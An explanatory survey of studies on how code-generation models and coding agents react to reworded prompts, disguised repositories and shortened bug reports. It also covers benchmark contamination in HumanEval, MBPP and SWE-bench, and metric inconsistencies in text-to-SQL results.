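A reworded programming task is easier to check than a reworded SQL question because unit tests pass any program that returns the right values. A reworded SQL question may also no longer specify which columns to return. In HumanEval, the function signature and worked examples can stay in the prompt when the description changes, and they still show what the function should return. If an edit changes the task, researchers can get the new expected outputs by running a new reference solution. But the tests cannot detect a paraphrase that changes the task by accident.

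### ReCode: the worst of many versions

*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to measure how sensitive code-generation models are to small changes in the prompt. Programs made about thirty kinds of meaning-preserving change to both benchmarks, in four groups:

| Part changed | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Description (typing errors) | "Write a function" | "Wrihe a function" |
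| Description (synonyms) | "long in a string" | "long in a chain" |
| Function name | `find_char_long` | `findCharLong` |
| Code syntax | a `for` loop | an equivalent `while` loop |
| Code layout | spaces at the start of a line | a tab |

For the last two groups, the prompt also included an altered version of the first half of the reference solution, and the model had to complete the function.

Many of the changes are random, so Wang and colleagues made five versions of each and defined three measures. The worst-case pass rate is the share of tasks that a model solves in every altered version. The relative drop is the difference between the original pass rate and the worst-case rate, divided by the original rate. The third measure is the share of tasks whose result flips, either from right to at least one wrong answer or from wrong to at least one right answer. Here is an invented example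 with five tasks and three versions of each:

| Task | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right |
| B | right | right | wrong | right |
| C | right | right | right | right |
| D | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| E | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The original pass rate is 3/5, or 60%. The model passes every version of only A and C, so the worst-case rate is 40% and the relative drop is (60 − 40)/60, or 33%. Two of the five tasks, B and D, flip (40%). Yet the model gets 9 of the 15 altered versions right, also 60%, so the ordinary gap is zero.

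The next table gives results for the largest versions of two open models, CodeGen (16 billion parameters, with extra training on Python) and InCoder (6 billion). All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark and change | CodeGen, original → worst case | Relative drop | InCoder, original → worst case | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, description | 30.5 → 12.8 | 58.0 | 15.2 → 6.7 | 56.0 |
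| HumanEval, function name | 30.5 → 21.3 | 30.0 | 15.2 → 9.8 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval, syntax | 54.9 → 15.9 | 71.1 | 32.3 → 7.9 | 75.5 |
| HumanEval, layout | 54.9 → 35.4 | 35.6 | 32.3 → 17.1 | 47.2 |
| MBPP, description | 40.7 → 16.3 | 59.9 | 19.9 → 3.1 | 84.5 |
| MBPP, function name | 40.7 → 27.9 | 31.3 | 19.9 → 8.7 | 56.2 |
| MBPP, syntax | 57.1 → 3.8 | 93.3 | 29.2 → 0.6 | 97.9 |
| MBPP, layout | 57.1 → 40.3 | 29.3 | 29.2 → 13.0 | 55.3 |

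These drops are large partly because the worst-case measure is strict. To pass the description test, a model has to solve a task under all ten kinds of change, in up to 50 versions. A model with an independent 2% chance of failing each version would get all 50 right only 36% of the time, a relative drop of 64%. Real failures tend to occur together, so the true failure rate per version is probably higher than 2%, but it may still be far below the 58% in the table.

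Edits that change a prompt's meaning have a similar effect. Five annotators compared 150 altered prompts with their originals, and a majority judged the meaning exactly preserved in 90% of them. If one in ten altered descriptions changes the meaning, a set of 50 versions contains about five that do, and a model has to get those right too. The worked examples in the prompt may sometimes help it do so.

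Some of the failures are certainly real. One MBPP task asks for a function "to determine whether all the numbers are different from each other are not". (The second "are" should be "or".) Translation into German and back changed this to "see if all numbers differ from each other", which is clearer. InCoder solved the original task, but its code for the new version returned the opposite answer.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models are most sensitive to changes in syntax. The number of versions can't explain this result, because syntax had fewer versions than descriptions did. But some of the edits were odd, such as adding loops that never run or giving variables random names. The result also concerns how models complete half-written code rather than how they understand a request.

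On HumanEval descriptions, 58 of CodeGen's 164 results flipped. About 29 went from solved to failed at least once, and about 29 from failed to solved at least once. Flips were more common in larger CodeGen models, which the researchers see as a possible sign of overfitting. A simpler explanation is that a model that solves more tasks has more right answers that can become wrong. GPT-J, one of the weakest models, had the lowest share of flips on these descriptions.

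### NLPerturbator: changes that users recognise

Chen and colleagues thought that many tests of this kind used changes that real users would rarely make. They drew on 43 papers about the robustness of language models, and on their own experience, to list 25 kinds of wording change. In a survey, they then asked programmers and researchers, 52 of whom had used language models to write code, whether each kind could occur in practice.

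Eighteen kinds passed, with support ranging from 50% for repeated words to 96% for synonyms. Respondents rejected the more artificial changes, such as scrambling all the letters of a word or attaching an unrelated web address. The researchers also added the three combinations that respondents suggested most often, such as a missing letter together with a keyboard error.

A program applied each change to HumanEval and to the 427 checked tasks in MBPP. Two of the researchers then read every altered prompt and judged whether it contained the intended change and looked natural. On average, 87% of the HumanEval prompts and 92% of the MBPP prompts looked natural, but only 21% and 41% did when the change was to substitute synonyms. The program took its synonyms from WordNet, and in one task about odd numbers it replaced "odd" with "queer". The researchers corrected the failures by hand and called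 the results HumanEval-R and MBPP-R. ReCode also took its synonyms from WordNet, and its makers checked only a sample.

The review included no direct question about whether each task had kept its meaning. This matters for grammatical changes because, for example, numbers that "are sorted" are not quite the same as numbers that "sort".

Six open models with 6 to 15.5 billion parameters then answered both versions. Across all the changes, average accuracy fell from 31.8% to 30.9% on HumanEval and from 47.1% to 46.2% on MBPP. The most harmful kind of change turned an instruction ("Write a function...") into a question ("Can you write..."). It lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on HumanEval and 2.9 points on MBPP. The average decreases of 4.8% to 6.1% in the paper's abstract are relative figures for this kind of change.

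InCoder's relative drop on altered HumanEval descriptions was 56% in ReCode and 5.6% in NLPerturbator, although both studies tested the 6-billion-parameter version and used many of the same kinds of edit. NLPerturbator's edits were cleaner, but the main difference is in the scoring. NLPerturbator averaged results over the altered prompts, while ReCode counted a task as solved only if the model passed on every altered prompt. The smaller figure is closer to what a user would experience when typing one request with one mistake.

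An average of one point can still hide serious mistakes. StarCoder, one of the six models, correctly ignored case when counting the distinct characters in a string, but counted upper- and lower-case letters separately when the word "it" appeared twice in the description. When an instruction to check whether a number is odd was reworded as a question, WizardCoder swapped true and false.

### Larger models

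Newer and larger models still lose some accuracy to typing errors. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied meaning-preserving changes to eight benchmarks, including HumanEval. Their main comparison of models averages the six multiple-choice tests, which involve no code generation. For each group of changes, it gives the loss from the most harmful one, in percentage points:

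| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing the questions did not lower scores much except for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that this may have made the questions more standard and therefore easier. Each model answered each version only once, so some of the loss could be ordinary variation between runs.

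### EvoEval: new tasks made from old ones

The changes in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (Xia, Deng and Zhang, 2024) go further. The paper presents EvoEval, a collection of 828 tasks that GPT-4 derived from HumanEval. Five of its seven sets change the task, with 100 tasks in each. The other two reword all 164 originals, one at greater length and one more briefly. One original task, which counts the vowels in a string, has these descendants:

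| Set | What the new task asks for |
|---|---|
| Difficult | Count vowels using a custom list of vowels as well |
| Creative | Create an alias, in an unusual story that still involves vowels and consonants |
| Subtle | Count only the lowercase vowels |
| Combine | Return the vowels in the names of planets, sorted by orbit |
| Tool use | Count how often each vowel occurs, with a helper function supplied |

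Because the answers to these tasks had changed, Xia and colleagues needed new tests. GPT-4 wrote a solution and some test inputs, and the researchers ran the solution to get the outputs. GPT-4 then added examples to the description and solved the task again. If the two solutions gave different outputs, the description was probably ambiguous, so GPT-4 rewrote it and the process started again. Finally, the researchers checked every task and solution by hand, which could catch errors that both of GPT-4's solutions shared and the automatic check would miss.

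Across 51 models, scores on the five task-changing sets were on average 39.4% lower than on HumanEval. The best models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, solved about 85% of HumanEval but only around half of the Difficult set. Xia and colleagues see the results as a sign of possible overfitting to HumanEval, but most of this drop can't support that conclusion, because they asked GPT-4 for harder tasks and a model that had never seen HumanEval would also do worse on them.

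The Subtle set is a better test because its tasks are about as long as the originals and require a similar program. A model that counts every vowel when asked to count only lowercase ones may be reproducing a familiar solution. Changes in ranking are also more informative than the average drop. Losses ranged from 19.6% to 47.7%, and some models that did well on HumanEval did much worse on the new tasks. These models may have memorised answers, or they may be weak at longer problems.

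The two reworded sets are closer to ReCode and NLPerturbator. Xia and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were more sensitive to rewording than their base models. However, the longer descriptions could add hints and the shorter ones could leave out examples, so these sets change how much help a model gets as well as the wording.

### Old and new contest problems

A rewritten task can show memorisation more clearly when compared with a task the model is unlikely to have memorised. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Beyond Retrieval* while building a benchmark for code search. They took problems from two releases of LiveCodeBench, which collects problems from recent programming contests. The older release has 167 problems from September 2024 to January 2025, and the newer has 175 from January to April 2025. The releases come from the same source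 and neighbouring months, so they are much easier to compare than the text-to-SQL benchmarks of different ages in SPENCE.

OpenAI's o1 model reworded each problem but kept the underlying algorithm, a method the researchers call counterfactual rewriting. For example, a problem about Alice sorting her books might become one about Marcus organising a collection. Tests that contained only numbers stayed the same. People checked that the two versions were equivalent, and the researchers confirmed that solutions that passed the original tests also passed the rewritten ones.

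Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote one solution to each version in each of five programming languages. The table shows the percentage that passed.

| Model | Contests | Original | Rewritten | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | older | 42.6 | 34.0 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | newer | 37.6 | 31.1 | 6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | older | 34.7 | 22.4 | 12.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | newer | 28.5 | 30.3 | −1.7 |

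If rewriting makes problems harder in itself, it should lower scores on both releases, but a model that has memorised the older problems should lose more on those. Claude's gap was 14.0 points larger on the older release, which strongly suggests that something other than the rewriting was involved. Gemini's was only 2.1 points larger, which could easily be chance with so few problems.

Xue and colleagues attribute both models' losses to leaked problems. Anthropic says Claude's knowledge is reliable up to January 2025, which falls between the two releases. But Claude's training data ran to July 2025, so it may have included the newer problems as well. Gemini's stated cutoff is also January 2025, yet it lost 6.5 points on contests that mostly took place after that date. Either its training data included later material or the rewriting made the problems harder for it.

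If rewriting only removed the benefit of memory, scores on the rewritten problems should reflect how hard the problems are. By that measure, the older problems were slightly easier than the newer ones for Gemini (34.0% compared with 31.1%) but much harder for Claude (22.4% compared with 30.3%). The models may have different strengths, but something besides lost memory could also have lowered Claude's score on the older set. The researchers mention two smaller influences: rewriting may have made vague problems clearer, and their checks may have removed solutions that passed only because the original tests were weak.

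### Measuring memorisation by sensitivity

Most studies of robustness in code generation report one figure for a whole set of prompts, as *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) points out. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) instead scored each item and compared the distributions to estimate "memorisation advantage", the extra accuracy a model has on data it saw in training. They assumed that accuracy would fall sharply after a slight change to a memorised item, but decline gradually on an item the model understood.

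They tested eight open models on 19 benchmarks, with five levels of change. For tasks that start from a description, such as those in HumanEval and MBPP, a language model wrote five paraphrases, which the researchers ordered by distance from the original. For tasks that start from code, such as repairing a bug, they renamed more and more variables with random names. Each model answered each version three times. The sensitivity of an item is the largest fall in average score from one level to the next:

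sensitivity = max (mⱼ − mⱼ₊₁),

where mⱼ is the average score at level j. Scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.50 and 0.47 would give a sensitivity of 0.38.

On code generation, most models had values below 0.4, though values were higher on MBPP than on the other benchmarks. StarCoder reached about 0.8 on APPS, a large collection of programming problems. According to the paper, StarCoder's training data included both APPS and CodeContest, another benchmark in the study. This makes the high APPS value plausible, but StarCoder showed no comparable rise on CodeContest, so the measure seems to miss some exposure to benchmark data.

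Sensitivity was surprisingly low on two benchmarks that researchers had often suspected of leaking into training data: 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a set of real Java bugs, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a set of security flaws. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned general patterns from these data.

They did not have full records of the training data, and they note that high sensitivity can come from a gap in knowledge as well as from memorisation. Low sensitivity is also ambiguous. A model that saw many copies of an item might tolerate small changes to it without understanding it any better, and a model that fails at every level has zero sensitivity because it has no accuracy to lose.

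Researchers can test for memorisation more directly when they know what a model trained on. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) compared versions of open models from before and after training on a particular body of code. They gave both versions the start of a function from that code and ran each completion on ten inputs. They counted a function's logic as memorised if only the later version reproduced its behaviour, in text that differed substantially from the original. This happened for 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions, which were selected for containing meaningful logic. A model can therefore memorise what code does without memorising its exact text, and such memorisation might survive a change of wording.

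### Repairing the model: CREME

Better training data might make models less sensitive to wording, but Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to repair trained models directly in *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing*. Their method, CREME, needs only one original prompt and one altered version of it. In one example, when the description of a task to compute 2ⁿ modulo p contained the misspellings "mmodulo" and "numerixs", Code Llama multiplied n by 2 instead of raising 2 to the power n.

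A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces vectors called hidden states. CREME first looks for the layer where the misspelling does the most damage. It runs the altered prompt, replaces the hidden states at one layer with those from the original prompt, and checks how much accuracy returns:

recovery = (accuracy after replacement − altered accuracy) / (original accuracy − altered accuracy).

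After trying every layer, it selects the one with the greatest recovery and adjusts a single matrix of weights there. The adjustment minimises

distance(altered, original) + 0.1 × distance(original after editing, original before editing),

where each distance is between hidden states at that layer. The first term makes the model treat the misspelled prompt more like the correct one, and the second discourages changes to how it handles correct prompts.

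Liu and colleagues edited two seven-billion-parameter models, Code Llama and Qwen2.5-Coder, and tested each edit on other prompts with the same kind of change. Their main comparison used prompts with missing prepositions and prompts with both a missing letter and a keyboard error. Averaged over both models, both kinds of change and both benchmarks, accuracy was 68.7% on the original prompts, 23.4% on the altered ones and 37.3% on the altered ones after editing. The paper describes the rise after editing as an improvement of 63%, but the edited models recovered only about 31% of the lost accuracy. Accuracy on correct prompts stayed within 1% of its earlier level.

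The loss of 45 points before editing is far larger than the average of about one point in NLPerturbator, even though the prompts came from HumanEval-R and MBPP-R. Liu and colleagues kept only prompts where the change lowered a model's pass rate by at least 30 points. This gave them failures to repair, but it may also have selected some prompts where the model was unlucky. Accuracy on those prompts would tend to rise in a new run without any edit.

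CREME also did modestly better than LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. LoRA raised average accuracy on the altered prompts to 33.9%. CREME recovered an average of about 30% of the lost accuracy across all 20 kinds of change, but only 16% when the change rephrased a whole sentence.

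## Bug reports restated for coding agents: variants of SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs in large software projects. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task pairs a repository (a project's files) with an issue, which is usually a bug report and sometimes a feature request. Researchers have restated these reports, and in one study also disguised the code, to test how much good scores depend on memory or on unusually detailed instructions.

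A model attempts each task as an agent. It reads the bug report, searches the files, runs commands and edits the code, then submits its changes as a patch. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests that the agent has not seen. One group fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other already passes on the original code and checks that the patch has not broken anything else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

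OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some of the original SWE-bench tasks had vague bug reports or unfair tests. In 2024, the company had engineers review 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard version.

### Why models may remember the fixes

Contamination is a particular risk for SWE-bench because its bug reports and their accepted fixes have been public for years, and many developers train models on code from the same projects.

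To check, OpenAI gave GPT-5 up to 15 turns per task to get details of the benchmark out of three other models. Given a fragment of a bug report from Django, a framework for building websites, GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote the exact condition that the fix had added. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another fix from the task's ID alone. All three models could reproduce the fix or the report's wording for at least some tasks. OpenAI does not say how many, so the examples prove exposure but not how much it raises scores.

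Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models only a bug report and the project's name and asked which file needed changing. Models identified the correct file for up to 76% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but for at most 53% of tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch. Those projects are also public and widely used, so general familiarity with well-known code cannot easily explain the difference. Some of it could still arise because the bugs in SWE-bench Verified are easier to locate.

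*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) questions whether memorisation matters much, citing the original SWE-bench paper, which found no link between a task's difficulty and the date of its fix. That finding covers only models from 2023, and a model trained on all the fixes would also show no link.

### Disguising the report and the code

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, first measured what models had memorised. They gave the model each bug report a little at a time, and experts judged whether it supplied details it had not yet received. Every model supplied such details on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled specific parts of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

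The researchers then made four kinds of change, each meant to leave the task itself the same:

- **Rewording the report.** One language model paraphrases and reorders the report and drops details that the task does not need. A second model checks that every requirement is still there and restores any that are missing. An engineer then reviews the result.
- **Renaming the code.** The project's files, functions and classes get new names, so Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The files themselves stay the same. A program translates the names in everything the agent reads, including the report, and translates its commands back.
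- **Reordering the code.** Functions and classes appear in a different order within their files.
- **Rewriting the code.** A model rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, bug included.

For the last two, the researchers kept a new version only if the tests for the bug still failed and the other tests still passed. To save computing time, they changed only the code that the real fix affects.

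All the models ran in mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that works through a command line. Each model attempted three versions of every task, each altered differently. The table shows the average percentage solved on SWE-bench Verified.

| Version | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 |
| Reworded report | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| Renamed code | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 |
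| Reordered code | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 |
| Rewritten code | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
| All four changes | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 |

Rewording the report did not change the scores of two of the models and lowered the third's by 2.0 points. Renaming the code lowered all three scores by between 6.0 and 7.4 points and accounted for DeepSeek's whole loss. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell from 56.7% to 42.3% under all four changes. It was tested on only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its loss is not comparable with the others.

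The agents also took more actions. DeepSeek's average rose from 46 per task to 100, and more than 80% of the extra actions were for exploring the code. On one Django bug, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and produced the same patch.

### Memory, familiarity or helpful names?

Chen and colleagues conclude that strong scores on SWE-bench partly reflect memory of a repository's surface features. However, names also help explain what code does. A programmer could guess that a `QuerySet` relates to queries, while `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting. Renaming could therefore slow down even an agent that had never seen Django. Renaming also lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by 4.0 points on SWE-QA, a set of questions about how code works, where there is no bug fix to remember.

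The researchers tested whether the changes themselves made tasks harder by running GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that postdated its release. The tasks came from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new issues. The model solved 17.3% of them with or without the four changes, which supports memorisation as the explanation.

The support is limited because 17.3% is only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini failed about a quarter of the tasks it had solved before the changes. The same proportion here would be four or five tasks, and chance could hide a loss of that size. A stronger test would compare each model's losses on the tasks it had recalled, which the experts' judgements already identify, with its losses on the rest.

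Even a drop in performance that does come from familiarity can have two sources, and renaming interferes with both. The model may have memorised the fix for a particular bug, which is an unfair advantage. It may also have a general familiarity with Django's code, which is a real skill but would not help it with a company's private code.

The result for reworded reports doesn't rule out memorisation, since the models had recalled details of most of the tasks. A reworded report describes the same bug in the same files, so memorised details can still help a model, as they can with reworded Spider questions.

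### Shorter requests remove information

People who use coding assistants rarely write full bug reports. In *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), Garg, Steenhoek and Huang used patterns from real developers' messages to rewrite benchmark tasks as requests like those users type. In *RealSWE* (2026), Kim, Gwon and colleagues point out that these rewrites change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which one affects performance. Their benchmark varies the wording and the information separately.

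Developers stated only the problem in 88% of 718 opening requests they had sent to coding agents, sometimes adding an incidental detail such as a link. The same was true of 7% of the reports in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. One of the shortened requests in RealSWE reads "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command."

The researchers selected 381 tasks whose reports contained every kind of information they wanted to study. GPT-5.4 sorted each report's sentences by kind of information and rewrote them in a casual style. When the rewritten reports contained only as much information as real requests, the average score of seven models fell from 46.8% to 40.4%.

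To find the cause, the researchers removed one kind of information at a time. The table shows the results for the 192 bug fixes, averaged here over the four models in this test.

| Request | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Original report | 56.3 |
| Same information, casual wording | 56.2 |
| … without incidental details | 54.5 |
| … and without the software environment | 55.2 |
| … and without steps to reproduce the bug | 54.4 |
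| … and without the desired behaviour | 46.4 |

The casual wording had almost no effect. Removing the first three kinds of information lowered scores by 1.8 points in total, and removing the description of what the program should do lowered them by another 8.0. Kim and colleagues removed this description last, when the models had little other information, but it also helped in the other combinations they tried. The seven models did not include the strongest available, which might be better at working out what the user wants.

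Even a model that had never seen the bug would need to know the correct behaviour, so this loss is not evidence of memorisation. It may not be evidence of weakness either, because if a request leaves the correct behaviour open, several fixes may be reasonable, but the tests accept only the behaviour the project's developers chose.

Memorisation can narrow this kind of gap. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the report does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A model with that knowledge loses little when the report is shortened. Memorising a task should therefore make a model more sensitive to the removal of familiar cues and less sensitive to the removal of information.

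*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) found a much larger loss. Removing one to three kinds of information from each report reduced one open model's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7% over 700 altered reports. Details of the error seemed to matter most, and the expected behaviour less. This does not contradict RealSWE, where every request still described the failure. The margins of error in the ranking also overlap, so the order is uncertain.

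### SWE-bench as a headline measure

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, citing flawed tests and contamination. Engineers had examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions. A correct patch that uses a different name fails, but a model that has memorised the original fix can pass. A higher score on such tasks may only reflect more exposure to the benchmark.

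OpenAI's probes had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation in SWE-bench Pro, which it recommended as a replacement. OpenAI later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken. By then, the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a revision that repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. The leading systems now solve almost all of those that remain. The original code fixes are still older than the models, so the revision does not rule out memorisation.

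Tests can also be too lenient. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected about 20% of the patches. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

Some organisations still use the benchmark with adjustments. The research group Epoch AI considers it mainly a test of simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects, but runs 484 of the 500 tasks. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened several SWE-bench sets for signs of memorisation and excluded the suspect tasks from the headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7.

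### Recovering the missing details

A text-to-SQL system has little to consult besides the question and the database, even when it works as an agent. A coding agent can read the repository's documentation, existing tests and other code that uses the faulty function, and it can run the program to reproduce the bug. A shortened bug report therefore tests whether the agent can find the information the user left out.

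In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten the reports in SWE-bench Verified, mainly by removing code snippets and error messages. Given only the short versions, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code extensively and tried several solutions, while Qwen 3 Coder relied more on prior knowledge. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 Coder's correct assumptions inflated its score. Researchers cannot tell from a pass rate whether an agent explored the code or relied on prior knowledge, so they also need to read the record of what it did.

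In another condition, the agents had to question a simulated user who had the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Claude usually looked through the code first, then asked roughly four questions per task about what it could not settle from the code. Qwen asked roughly six, including some it could have answered from the code. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which real users often would not know.

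When asking was optional, most models were bad at judging whether to ask. Qwen never asked a question, even when instructed that questions were critical to success. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same instructions, judged correctly in 89% of cases whether it needed to ask.

In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) replaced all 500 reports with a vague opening request and let the agents question a simulated user. GPT-5-mini solved 34.3% of the tasks in OpenHands, a standard agent. When instructed to list the details it did not know and ask about them, it solved 58.8%. GPT-5 rose from 47.5% to 58.0% with the same instructions. Much of the loss on vague requests therefore came from agents not asking for information that would have let them fix the bug.

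## When a gap in scores is evidence: metrics, matched items and wrong labels

Researchers still test new text-to-SQL models on Spider-Syn, Spider-Realistic and Spider-DK, and usually report one score for each set beside the score on Spider's development set. A gap between the two scores can reflect how much synonyms or missing knowledge hurt a model, but it can also come from the metric, the choice of questions, chance or mistakes in the gold queries. Results from 2025 and 2026 contain examples of each of these other causes.

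### Two metrics in one table

OmniSQL is a family of three open models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Its makers fine-tuned versions of the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder on Spider, BIRD and 2.5 million synthetic questions about 16,583 invented databases. They also tested many other models, and later papers often copy their figures. In the main table of *OmniSQL*, GPT-4o scores 70.9% on Spider's development set and 72.9% on Spider-DK, so it seems to do better on questions chosen because they require rarely seen knowledge than on ordinary ones.

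The two scores use different metrics. The OmniSQL team used test-suite accuracy (TS) for Spider's development set, Spider-Syn and Spider-Realistic because these come with the extra databases that TS requires. Spider-DK has no such databases, so they used execution accuracy (EX), which is more lenient. They also used EX for Spider's test set, where GPT-4o scores 83.2%.

*Progress-SQL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both metrics for several models, including the paper's own, which was rewarded in training for improving a query over several attempts. All four models in this table have seven billion parameters, and the scores are percentages.

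| Model | Spider, EX | Spider, TS | Spider-Syn, EX | Spider-Syn, TS | Spider-DK, EX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 79.7 | 73.8 | 70.9 | 62.3 | 66.9 |
| OmniSQL | 85.8 | 81.0 | 77.0 | 70.2 | 74.6 |
| SQL-R1 | 81.8 | 67.6 | 73.7 | 58.0 | 69.9 |
| Progress-SQL | 87.1 | 80.9 | 76.6 | 68.8 | 75.9 |

SQL-R1 repeats GPT-4o's pattern. It appears to gain 2.3 points when its TS on Spider is compared with its EX on Spider-DK, but it loses 11.9 points when EX is used for both. OmniSQL-7B loses 11.2 points when EX is used for both, but only 5.1 in its makers' own table, which gives TS for Spider (81.2%) and EX for Spider-DK (76.1%). Nobody has published GPT-4o's EX on Spider's development set alongside these figures. If it exceeded GPT-4o's TS by only as much as OmniSQL-7B's EX exceeds its TS, GPT-4o would lose about 3 points on Spider-DK instead of gaining 2.

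Even when both benchmarks are scored with the same metric, the size of the gap depends on which metric is used. From Spider to Spider-Syn, the four models lose 8.1 to 10.5 points in EX and 9.6 to 12.1 in TS. This is probably because the models write more wrong queries for the reworded questions, and some of those return the right result by chance on the single database that EX checks.

### Copied figures

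Mixed metrics are more misleading when other researchers copy the numbers without the explanation. *ACE-SQL* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) lists OmniSQL-7B at 81.2% on Spider's development set, 69.7% on Spider-Syn and 76.2% on Spider-Realistic. Its tables describe every figure as execution accuracy, but these three are OmniSQL's TS figures.

The mistake can reverse a ranking. ACE-SQL scores 73.7% on Spider-Syn, apparently 4.0 points ahead of OmniSQL-7B. If the heading is correct and that score is EX, the comparable figure for OmniSQL-7B is the 77.0% that Zhang and colleagues measured, which puts ACE-SQL 3.3 points behind. On Spider-Realistic, the same correction turns a 3.3-point lead into a 1.0-point deficit. However, Chen and colleagues report using each benchmark's own scoring code, which for Spider may mean TS. In that case, the comparison is fair and only the heading is wrong.

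The main table in *SQLoom* lists the same 81.2% in its EX column. This gives SQLoom a lead of 7.5 points over OmniSQL-7B on Spider's development set, compared with 2.9 if both scores are EX. *SERL-SQL* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains a different mistake, listing 85.4% as the Spider test score of an older model, CodeS-7B. The ACE-SQL and SQLoom tables both give 85.4% as that model's development score and 83.5% as its test score.

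A large difference between a model's development and test scores can be a sign that the two were measured with different metrics. OmniSQL-7B's developers report a score 6.7 points higher on Spider's test set than on its development set. When Zhang and colleagues used execution accuracy (EX) for both, the difference was 1.4 points.

Researchers also need to produce the queries in the same way on both sets. A model can write one query per question (greedy decoding), or write several and keep the answer that most of them agree on (majority voting). In the OmniSQL table, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B loses 10.3 points from Spider to Spider-Syn with greedy decoding and 10.2 with a vote among eight queries. Comparing its voted score on Spider with its greedy score on Spider-Syn would give a gap of 14.0 points.

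### Comparing questions with their own originals

Spider-Syn contains a version of every development question, so the whole development set is the right comparison. Spider-DK comes from only 535 of the 1,034 questions and Spider-Realistic from 508, but recent papers usually compare both with the whole development set.

The results from 2021 show how much this can matter. The 535 questions from which Gan and colleagues made Spider-DK were 3.6 points easier than the whole development set for RAT-SQL with BERT, and 4.0 points harder for the version with GAP:

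| Parser | Spider-DK | Gap from the whole development set | Gap from the 535 originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAT-SQL with BERT | 40.9 | 28.8 | 32.4 |
| RAT-SQL with GAP | 44.1 | 27.7 | 23.7 |

The two parsers seem about equally sensitive to the missing knowledge when their scores are compared with those on the whole set, but their gaps differ by 8.7 points when the comparison uses only the matching originals. An error of about 4 points in either direction mattered little when gaps were near 30 points, but it is larger than some of the gaps researchers now report.

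Comparing scores on Spider-Realistic with scores on the whole Spider development set probably overstates the effect of rewriting. Deng and colleagues left out many of the simplest questions, so most models would probably score lower on the original versions of the 508 selected questions than on the whole set. Progress-SQL-7B falls from 87.1% on Spider to 84.1% on Spider-Realistic, and some or all of that 3.0-point drop may come from the harder selection.

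Spider-DK also contains 270 questions that nobody edited, which dilute the gap. Suppose OmniSQL-7B would score 85.8% on the 535 originals, the same as on the whole development set. It would then get 459 of them right, compared with 399 on Spider-DK. The 60 lost answers must all come from the 265 edited questions, apart from any effect of the small changes to three databases:

60 / 265 ≈ 23 points.

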